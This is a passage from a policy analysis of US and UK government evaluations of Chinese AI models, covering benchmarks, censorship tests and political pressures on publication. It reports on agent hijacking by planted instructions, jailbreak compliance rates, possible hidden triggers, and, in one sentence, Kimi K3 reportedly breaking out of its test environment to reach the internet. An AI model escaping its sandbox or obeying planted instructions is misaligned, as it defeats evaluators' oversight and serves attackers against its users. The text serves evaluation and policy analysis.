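| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months behind |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Similar to GPT-5.2 of December 2025 |
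| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Not named | Far behind on cyber tasks |

OpenAI makes the GPT models and gpt-oss, and Anthropic makes Opus and Mythos. Kimi comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and GLM from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI.

### Capability, security, censorship and adoption

The evaluations cover several different things, and only some of them concern safety. Capability tests measure how well a model does tasks such as mathematics or programming. A good mathematics score poses no danger and mainly interests buyers and people who follow the competition between the two countries, but a good score on cyber tasks matters for safety because criminals could use the same skill.

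Security and safeguard tests bear most directly on safety. Many companies now use models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email. CAISI describes agent hijacking as an attack in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, so that it works for the attacker instead of its user. Evaluators also check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and whether it still refuses after a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get round its refusals.

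Censorship tests measure how often a model repeats the Chinese government's version of events. This matters to anyone who relies on the model for history or news, but it does not make the model a danger to the computer it runs on. Adoption figures, usually download counts, indicate roughly how many people a fault could affect, but not whether the model has one.

CAISI's report on DeepSeek covered all of these and price as well. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* said the models lagged "in performance, cost, security and adoption". This list groups being less popular with being easy to hijack, though they are not the same kind of failing.

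### DeepSeek in 2025

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.

The security results were much worse for DeepSeek. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but with a common jailbreak it answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions.

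Small flaws in the method can't explain a gap as large as the one between 8% and 94%. The hijacking result is harder to interpret, because NIST's announcement gives only the ratio and not the underlying rates. A twelvefold difference could mean 12% against 1%, which would be a modest problem, or 96% against 8%, which would mean that nearly every attack worked.

According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models from their published weights and did not use DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added filters. CAISI acknowledged in a later report that tests of Chinese developers' own services might give different results, especially on security. Its figures are therefore a fair guide for a company that downloads DeepSeek and adds no protection, but a weaker one for somebody using DeepSeek's app. The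 best American comparison would be gpt-oss, which people also download and run themselves, but the announcement gives only a combined jailbreak figure for the American models.

DeepSeek published higher scores than CAISI did on some benchmarks, particularly in software engineering. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* lists the researchers' explanations, including different software around the model, different limits on how much the model could write, and chance. So CAISI's lower scores do not show that DeepSeek cheated.

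Downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. R1 came out that month, so the growth started from a low base.

### Kimi K2 Thinking

In December 2025 CAISI published a much shorter evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, using eight capability benchmarks. It judged the model the most capable from China at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, "in particular" in cyber and mathematics. CAISI's own figures are more favourable. On the two cyber benchmarks, K2 Thinking solved 50.5% of the tasks in CVE-Bench, compared with 36.7% for V3.1, and both models solved 40% of those in Cybench. On one mathematics test K2 Thinking scored 93.1%, the highest score in the comparison, which included GPT-5.

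Few people had adopted it. A month after release, users had downloaded it a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 at the same age, and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss. Downloads are a rough measure, since one download can serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers. Download counts also exclude modified versions. Luong (2026) reported in *Two Loops*, written for a US congressional commission, that by March 2026 other developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing site Hugging Face.

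### How censored are the models?

In the 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. For K2 Thinking, CAISI published a more useful measure, the average share of the party's talking points that a model agreed with when asked about them. K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions and warned readers not to compare these scores with those in the DeepSeek report.

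The evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 include no censorship results. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has asked the Commerce Department to explain the omission. The published results do not support the claim in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI has found the models aligning more closely with the party with every release, in English as well as Mandarin. K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as the older R1-0528, and CAISI called it "relatively uncensored" in English.

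The best independent check came from Vals AI, a company that tests models. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions in several languages. Chinese models generally gave more pro-China answers, and more so in Chinese than in English, which fits CAISI's results. But the national groups overlapped. Some American models occasionally repeated official Chinese claims, and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash, when asked whether China violates human rights, answered yes and cited extensive documentation.

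Ozerov's results also show how much a censorship score depends on the test. Forcing the models to answer yes or no sometimes changed the results substantially, and the models then reasoned more often about what answer the tester expected. Telling a model it was working for an American company generally made its answers less favourable to China. An evaluator also has to decide which claims count as misleading, and Ozerov openly defined a positive portrayal of the Chinese government from "a Western liberal-democratic perspective". CAISI's finding that the Chinese models lean towards Beijing is probably right, but this kind of test isn't precise enough to support a single multiple such as "four times".

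### What "about 8 months" means

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and estimated that the model trailed the best American ones by about eight months. The scores below are percentages, except in the last row.

| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
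| PortBench | Software | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | No result | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Aggregate score | All | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

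CAISI calculated the aggregate score by adapting item response theory, a method from educational testing. If two pupils each answer twelve questions correctly, but not the same twelve, an examiner needs to know how hard the questions were to tell who did better. The method estimates the pupils' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, by finding the values that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats models as the pupils and tasks as the questions.

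In the simple version that CAISI uses, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

The model's odds of success (its chance of succeeding divided by its chance of failing) are then e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI sets the scale so that a 400-point lead in ability multiplies the odds by ten.

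GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points, so its odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, V4's odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, a 93% chance of success. On a harder task that V4 solves one time in ten, V4's odds are 1 to 9 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 9, or 61%.

CAISI converted the score into months by finding an American model with similar results, GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The statistical uncertainty in V4's score is 28 points either way. American models had gained roughly 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, so 28 points correspond to a little under a month of progress at that pace.

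The choice of benchmarks matters much more. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 did badly. That makes its estimate more credible than DeepSeek's, though a different reasonable set of benchmarks could still have given a lag of five or ten months.

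A single score also hides uneven performance. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, all in mathematics or science, but scored 14 to 17 points lower in cyber, abstract reasoning and PortBench. The formula assumes that a better model is better by the same factor at everything, which is not true here. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, V4's only abstract reasoning test, counted as much as its three mathematics tests combined. V4's only cyber result was partly an estimate, because CAISI ran a sample of the tasks and inferred the rest. For a buyer who wants help with mathematics, the separate scores are more useful than the eight-month figure.

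The figure also doesn't predict when DeepSeek will catch up. The best American score rose by about 260 points between Opus 4.6 in February and GPT-5.5 in April, which is more than the gap between V4 and Opus 4.6. DeepSeek might need much more or much less than eight months to match GPT-5.5.

### Benchmarks that outsiders cannot check

CAISI keeps some of its tests private because developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain the answers. The model then scores well without having the skill. V4's results are consistent with this. It was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test of software engineering, but 16 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published. The larger gap doesn't prove that V4 was trained on public questions, because PortBench also tests a different skill, rewriting a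 program in another programming language.

Because PortBench's tasks are secret, outsiders cannot check whether they are sensible, whether the marking is right, or whether something in the set-up favours American models. CAISI promised in May 2026 to publish a detailed description, which would help even if the tasks stayed secret.

The verdict on V4 is based on more than PortBench. The ARC Prize Foundation, not the government, keeps the private ARC-AGI-2 questions, although a few other organisations may have seen them. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. Anyone with enough computing power can download V4 and repeat the public tests.

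CAISI also tried to treat the Chinese models fairly. It used the settings their developers recommended and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond to check that its installation was working properly. For GLM-5.2, it gave the mathematics questions with a prompt that Z.ai had written. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without the prompt, which shows how easily an evaluator could underestimate an unfamiliar model by accident.

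### Which American model is the right price comparison?

In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". Its evidence was that one American model cost on average 35% less than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. That supports a claim about that one model better than a claim about American models in general.

CAISI explained its choice of comparison model more fully for V4. It excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the unit of text by which developers charge), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI then compared the two models' costs on tasks that both had solved. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI left out PortBench because its cost method did not work with the scoring, and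 ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini.

The filter puts DeepSeek at a disadvantage because it removes every expensive American competitor from the comparison. GPT-5, which CAISI considered about as capable as V4, did not pass. This is reasonable if the question is whether a thrifty buyer could do as well with an American model, but UK AISI got a very different result with another comparator. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), V4 cost $0.28 per task on cyber tasks that both models always solved, while Opus 4.5, which had similar cyber skills, cost $12.50, or about 45 times as much. The two institutes also used different tasks, but most of the contrast surely comes from comparing V4 with an expensive American model instead of the cheapest suitable one.

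Neither price comparison is directly about safety. A very cheap model is more useful to criminals, as it is to everyone else, but CAISI did not present its cost results that way.

### GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the best of the recent evaluations. Its 21 pages describe each benchmark, state which are private and explain how CAISI configured the American models for each test. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026, roughly level with GPT-5.2 overall and with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. That put it about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber.

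| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21 | 38 | 41 | 57 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 39 | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| PortBench (software) | 42 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91 | 91 | 96 | 93 |

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests. CAISI disagreed, largely because the model did poorly on PortBench. As with V4, the gap was small or absent on some popular public tests and large on newer or private ones.

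CAISI reported good security results as well as bad ones. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. The model also resisted attacks devised by CAISI's software for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the American closed models. GLM-5.2 did much better than DeepSeek had in 2025. CAISI had changed its tests in the meantime, so the two results don't measure progress exactly, but they do show that Chinese models are not inevitably easy to hijack.

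GLM-5.2's safeguards were less impressive. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused in ten longer cyber tasks that lacked such wording. It also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models did. CAISI's biology test measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct, so it cannot show how much they would have helped a criminal.

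CAISI ran these safeguard tests on the American models as the public gets them, with their developers' filters on, and on GLM-5.2 without added filters, as someone who downloaded it would run it. CAISI noted that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so the results show only how easy GLM-5.2 is to misuse with its refusals in place.

### Kimi K3, with American safeguards switched off

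UK AISI and CAISI published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release, and updated it on 12 August. The assessment is preliminary and covers only cyber capabilities. In its tests, K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
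| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks completed at ExploitBench's highest level, of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated exercise | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

The American average of 76% comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 completed the whole simulated exercise in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The institutes pointed out that the exercise had no active defenders, so success does not show that a model could defeat a well-protected organisation.

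The institutes did not name the American models in the comparison. The highest ExploitBench score in the GLM-5.2 report was Mythos Preview's 57%, so they had probably included newer models or changed the set-up. GLM-5.2's score rose from 21% to 24% between the two reports, and the institutes did not explain why. That change is small compared with the gap between K3 and the American models, but it is more than a third of the gap between K3 and GLM-5.2. UK AISI names American models in other reports, including cyber results for GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and for two versions of GPT-6, according to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

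K3's aggregate cyber score is the least reliable number in the assessment. For other models the institutes combined several benchmarks, but K3's score comes from ExploitBench alone, because the way the model was hosted limited what they could run. All 41 ExploitBench tasks concern one piece of browser software. The institutes said that K3's margin of error was therefore larger, but a margin calculated from these tasks cannot account for K3 being much better or worse at kinds of cyber work that the benchmark leaves out. ExploitBench and the simulated exercise both put K3 behind the best American models, so it almost certainly did trail them, though the size of the gap is much less certain.

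The institutes' treatment of safeguards has attracted attention because it looks like a double standard. They switched off the American developers' system-level safeguards, the separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. They reported that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting the tasks, but not how well the American safeguards would have worked.

CAISI had a good reason for switching off the American models' filters. If a filter stops a model from attempting a task, the evaluator records a failure even when the model could have succeeded. Leaving the filters on would have understated the American models' capabilities and made the comparison meaningless. The institutes also stated clearly that the public versions have these safeguards enabled.

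The finding about K3's safeguards is true, but the assessment doesn't show how much worse they were than other developers' safeguards. CAISI had made that comparison properly for GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier. The institutes may have lacked time, since they published within a week.

The arrangement also makes the headline result easy to misread. Ordinary criminals cannot use the unfiltered American models that scored 76%. They can choose between an American model that may refuse to help and a downloadable Chinese one that scores 32% and does not refuse. K3 could therefore increase the danger more than its low ranking suggests. To measure this, the institutes would have to test how much help each model gives in the version people can obtain.

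### Do other testers agree?

UK AISI's separate study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro is the strongest support for CAISI's cyber results. UK AISI used 70 of its own short tasks, with five attempts at each, and the simulated exercise. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier, including Opus 4.6, the model CAISI had also matched it with. V4 matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the simulated exercise, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4 did worse than a weaker Anthropic model that was seven months old.

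UK AISI concluded that the best open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in cyber, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It put less weight on the simulated exercise because it had fewer tests of that kind. The two institutes are not completely independent, since they work together and CAISI runs its tests on UK AISI's Inspect software. But they used different tasks and reached similar results.

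UK AISI also admitted that it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it had not looked for the settings that gave their best performance. The same could be true of CAISI, despite its efforts with GLM-5.2. The institutes ran these tests without the developers, who know their own models best. A fixed limit on the amount of text can also lower the score of a model that needs to reason at length.

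CAISI placed GLM-5.2 well behind Mythos and Opus 4.8, but some private researchers rated it more highly. ChinaTechNews's *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it equalled Mythos in some bug-finding tests. The security company Semgrep found that it beat Opus 4.8 on some benchmarks. These results may not conflict with CAISI's, because finding a flaw is a different task from those in ExploitBench, and the researchers agreed that GLM-5.2 trailed in other areas. But they are a good reason not to treat CAISI's single cyber score as a measure of every cyber skill.

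Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 465* that Kimi K3 typically matched or trailed the leading American models on the standard benchmarks and showed signs of brittleness. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge, but his description fits the pattern in CAISI's results. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's poor cyber scores may be due to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This is plausible because the public versions of American models refuse much cyber work and so provide few answers to copy, but the joint assessment did not test the idea.

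Models can also cheat on tests. Khanna's letter cites a researcher's report that K3 broke out of its test environment and reached the open internet during a third-party test in August. A model that does this might look up answers instead of working them out, so evaluators need to check how it got its score.

### What HCSEC could see and the AI institutes cannot

The AI institutes have two advantages that HCSEC lacked. They test American models on the same tasks, so readers can make the comparison that was missing for Huawei. With open-weight models, they also largely avoid the problem of binary equivalence, because they can test the same files that users run. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from the same public site as other users and chose the compressed version that Z.ai appears to use for its own customers. K3 was an exception, because the institutes published their first results before Moonshot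 released the weights.

HCSEC could read Huawei's source code, but nobody can read a model's weights in that way. The weights are billions of numbers adjusted by training, and even the developer cannot find a hidden instruction by looking through them. The closest thing to source code is the training data and the record of how the developer used it, and CAISI had neither for the Chinese models. Most of what outsiders know about DeepSeek's data comes from the company. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's statement that it trained the base version of its V3 model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models. CAISI cannot confirm this from the weights.

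HCSEC also learned a great deal from seeing how Huawei worked, including its cluttered build computers, ignored coding rules and repairs that introduced new faults. The AI institutes see almost nothing of this kind. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of those 31 had results available by launch. The companies may have done more testing in private.

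The lack of access matters most when testing for deliberate sabotage. A developer could in principle train a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase or subject, and a benchmark would miss this unless it happened to include the trigger. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 covers capabilities, hijacking and safeguards, but does not describe a search for hidden triggers.

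One published example of what such a search might find comes from the American security company CrowdStrike, which reported that DeepSeek R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek intended this, and it could be an accidental effect of training the model to avoid those subjects. CAISI could look for more cases by giving Chinese and American models thousands of ordinary programming jobs and changing only the names and places in them.

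## Do politics and double standards shape what AI institutes publish?

Political decisions have influenced which models CAISI reports on, when its results appear and how officials present them. There is no public evidence that anyone changed a score. Unpublished results are harder to judge, because the US government has said very little about why it delayed some reports and stopped others.

### The instruction to look for propaganda

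CAISI publishes evaluations of Chinese models because the White House told it to. The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* directed it to study advanced Chinese models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of their "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship".

This determined in advance which country and which suspected fault would be examined, but not the result. Britain also set up HCSEC to examine a single company, and its engineers still found real flaws. Censorship is also a fair subject for a government to study, since many people may learn their history from these models.

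The plan gave CAISI no matching instruction for American models. Instead, it said that government agencies should buy only from developers whose models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The same list of actions told NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risks. The administration was changing the political content of its own guidance while asking CAISI to measure political bias in Chinese models. CAISI's measurements may still be accurate, but it did not design its censorship tests to measure how often American models repeat the US government's version of events, which a buyer in Brazil or India might also want to know.

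CAISI also has a promotional role. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists its new duties, which include ensuring "U.S. dominance of international AI standards" and guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. CAISI reports on competitors of the companies it is meant to help, whereas Britain had no large telecoms manufacturer of its own that stood to gain from a bad report when HCSEC inspected Huawei.

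### "American AI dominates"

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the DeepSeek report of September 2025 to promote American AI. In NIST's announcement, he said the report was "clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that this showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

The report itself was more cautious. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quoted its warning that including a model was not a claim of the model's "superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". CAISI also called the results preliminary and said its measurements had known limitations.

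The warning contradicts Lutnick if taken literally, but government scientists often add such wording to reports that name commercial products. Lutnick was right about the ranking, since CAISI's figures put the best American model ahead on almost every benchmark. But he went beyond the evidence when he generalized from DeepSeek to "foreign AI", because CAISI had tested only three foreign models, all from one Chinese company. He also treated poor performance as a sign of danger, although the hijacking and jailbreak results were the real grounds for concern.

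NIST's own summary was slanted too, since it included the overbroad claim about DeepSeek's prices. Later publications were drier. UK AISI and CAISI included no politician's statement in their assessment of Kimi K3, and they explained several of the assessment's weaknesses. CAISI has also published findings that favoured Chinese developers, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to known hijacking attacks. If political officials were removing anything that made Chinese models look good, they would probably have removed that finding.

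### Delayed and missing results

The earliest reported delay benefited DeepSeek. The former State Department official who counted CAISI's five reports recalls in Just Security that the centre tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders "proved indecisive". CAISI's first public report on DeepSeek came out eight months after R1.

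This account comes from one person, who wants more testing and tougher restrictions on Chinese models. But that person led AI diplomacy at the State Department and claims to have seen the events directly. There is also a fairly innocent explanation for the delay. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, the day the new administration took office, and the department did not yet have a confirmed secretary. That would explain a delay of weeks better than one of months. In the meantime, downloads of DeepSeek's models grew rapidly, and buyers had no official American test results.

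The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported a broader intervention in June 2026, in which administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The Journal connected the pause with fears that criminals could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

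That is a legitimate reason to keep some results secret, because a detailed report on what an unreleased model can break into would interest attackers. The executive order itself pointed towards more secrecy. According to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, the order called for a "classified benchmarking process" for cyber capabilities and let the director of the NSA decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again where possible, and cited its work on DeepSeek's security flaws as an example of what the public would lose.

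The White House did not give the Journal a reason for the pause. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

CAISI continued to publish reports on Chinese models during the halt that officials had supposedly ordered. It released its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July and the joint assessment of K3 two weeks later. The order may have had exceptions, or officials may have relaxed it. By November, these reports had apparently stopped too. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

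In an August 2026 letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Ro Khanna asked Lutnick about the missing censorship results. He pointed out that the administration had directed CAISI to do this work in its own Action Plan. The words "as appropriate" gave the Commerce Department some freedom over what to publish, but they don't explain why it would stop publishing these results.

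The June pause cannot fully explain why CAISI dropped the censorship results, because CAISI had already left censorship out of its May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. It may have lacked the staff, or doubted a measure that depends so heavily on how the tester words the questions. Officials may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. They were weighing Beijing's reaction by November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a repost of a Reuters story. None of this establishes CAISI's reason.

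Khanna asked for answers by 1 September. Two months later, the Associated Press asked the White House about the centre's troubles, but the White House did not respond to specific questions.

### CAISI's leaders and the White House

In his letter, Khanna also asked why CAISI kept losing its leaders. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for all lawful purposes. If that is right, his removal is the clearest case of political interference at CAISI, and it arose from a dispute with an American company rather than anything to do with China.

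The next director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Khanna's account of the departure is inconsistent, stating at one point in the letter that Fall resigned and at another that public reporting indicated the White House had ousted him. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported a resignation with no stated reason. The head of NIST has been filling in since.

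The White House has meanwhile taken more direct control. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a story from The Information, in about April Lutnick invited two White House officials, Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to help manage CAISI. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House to report to the two men. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The administration has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

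Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might now alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It could benefit from both, since its annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some of the gaps in its publications may therefore be due to a lack of resources rather than a political motive.

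Kratsios's position is awkward for a different reason. He has publicly accused Moonshot of gaining access to advanced American chips and of distilling an Anthropic model to build K3, as Just Security recounts. His office has also discussed ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. He may well be right, but he now helps to manage the centre that tests Moonshot's products. The NCSC had a similar double role when it supervised HCSEC and advised ministers on Huawei. However, outside auditors checked HCSEC every year and Huawei's executives had to agree to the Oversight Board's reports, whereas CAISI has no comparable public check.

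### Two charges of a double standard

Critics of the American approach say CAISI names and ranks Chinese models while keeping most of what it learns about American ones private. CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to the Miami Herald. By the end of that month, it had published three reports on Chinese models. CAISI did not say how many of the evaluations covered American systems, but most of its work was clearly private.

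The US government has been secretive about both the arrangements for testing American models and the results, whereas Huawei's critics could read the terms of reference under which HCSEC worked. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed a description of the agreements from its website without explanation. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House later declined to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit group that had sued for them.

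The former State Department official makes the opposite charge against Britain, complaining that the international AI policy community has given China "a free pass" and that UK AISI's publications covered only American systems until 2026. If this is correct, it doesn't conflict with the other charge, which is about a different institute. Britain had an obvious reason to start with American models, because the British public used them most and they were the most capable, and UK AISI had been founded to study the most advanced systems. By 2025, though, Chinese models were good and popular enough to deserve a published test.

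Some of the imbalance has a practical cause. Evaluators can test an open-weight model and publish the results without its developer's consent. A government needs the company's help to test an American closed model before its release or with its filters switched off, and no American law requires the company to give it. A company that expects an embarrassing report may refuse next time or insist on secrecy.

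This explains the secrecy about unreleased models fairly well, but not why CAISI has no series of reports on American models already on sale. CAISI can buy access to those models, and it already publishes their scores for comparison with Chinese ones. This explanation also doesn't account for the treatment of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, which CAISI could have examined on its own, as it did GLM-5.2.

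Test results can still be published when a developer has consented to the testing. In late 2024 CAISI, under its earlier name, and UK AISI jointly published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. More recently, Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. These documents make British findings about American models public, but the company being tested writes them and can choose how much to include, whereas DeepSeek had no such control over CAISI's report.

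A better defence of the concentration on Chinese models is that their developers publish little safety testing, so buyers learn more from a government report on a Chinese model than from one on an American model that comes with a long safety document. But companies have an interest in presenting their own products well, and official tests are useful partly because they can expose misleading claims.

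### What the companies could say in reply

Huawei had by far the best opportunity to answer its evaluators. Kaspersky could respond formally in the United States, but largely without success. The Chinese AI developers seem to have had no chance to respond before publication.

| Case | Chance to respond | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, annual reports | Four seats on the Oversight Board, which worked by consensus | Huawei's executives agreed to reports that criticised it |
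| Kaspersky, US directive of 2017 | Written objections and a meeting after the order | The order stood unchanged |
| Kaspersky, German warning of 2022 | Three hours | BSI received no answer in time |
| Kaspersky, US ban of 2024 | Written reply to a proposed ban | Commerce rejected its proposed safeguards |
| DeepSeek, 2025; Moonshot, 2026 | No comment stage in the published announcements | The developers could publish their own results |

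Part of the difference is justified. CAISI's reports don't ban anything, so a developer has less to lose than Kaspersky did. Independent researchers can also repeat CAISI's public tests and report any mistakes.

That remedy doesn't work for private benchmarks such as PortBench. CAISI could instead send a developer its draft results, along with the model's answers to a few sample tasks, and publish any objections next to its conclusions. With an American closed model, evaluators and developers already talk as part of the testing agreement.

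Moonshot did not dispute the institutes' general finding that K3 is behind the American models. Before the joint assessment appeared, the company said that the model "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", according to Lawfare. Some outside rankings would have allowed a stronger claim, so the company's statement makes the institutes' finding easier to accept.

Chinese officials have responded more angrily, though mostly to other accusations. When the US Commerce Department reportedly banned DeepSeek from its staff's devices in March 2025, Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's Foreign Ministry, said China opposed "overstretching the concept of national security". Her remark appeared in *US Commerce dept reportedly mulls DeepSeek ban* (2025), an article in Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party. Her warning is fair in general, but a department has good reason to be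 careful about sending its staff's questions to a Chinese company's servers.

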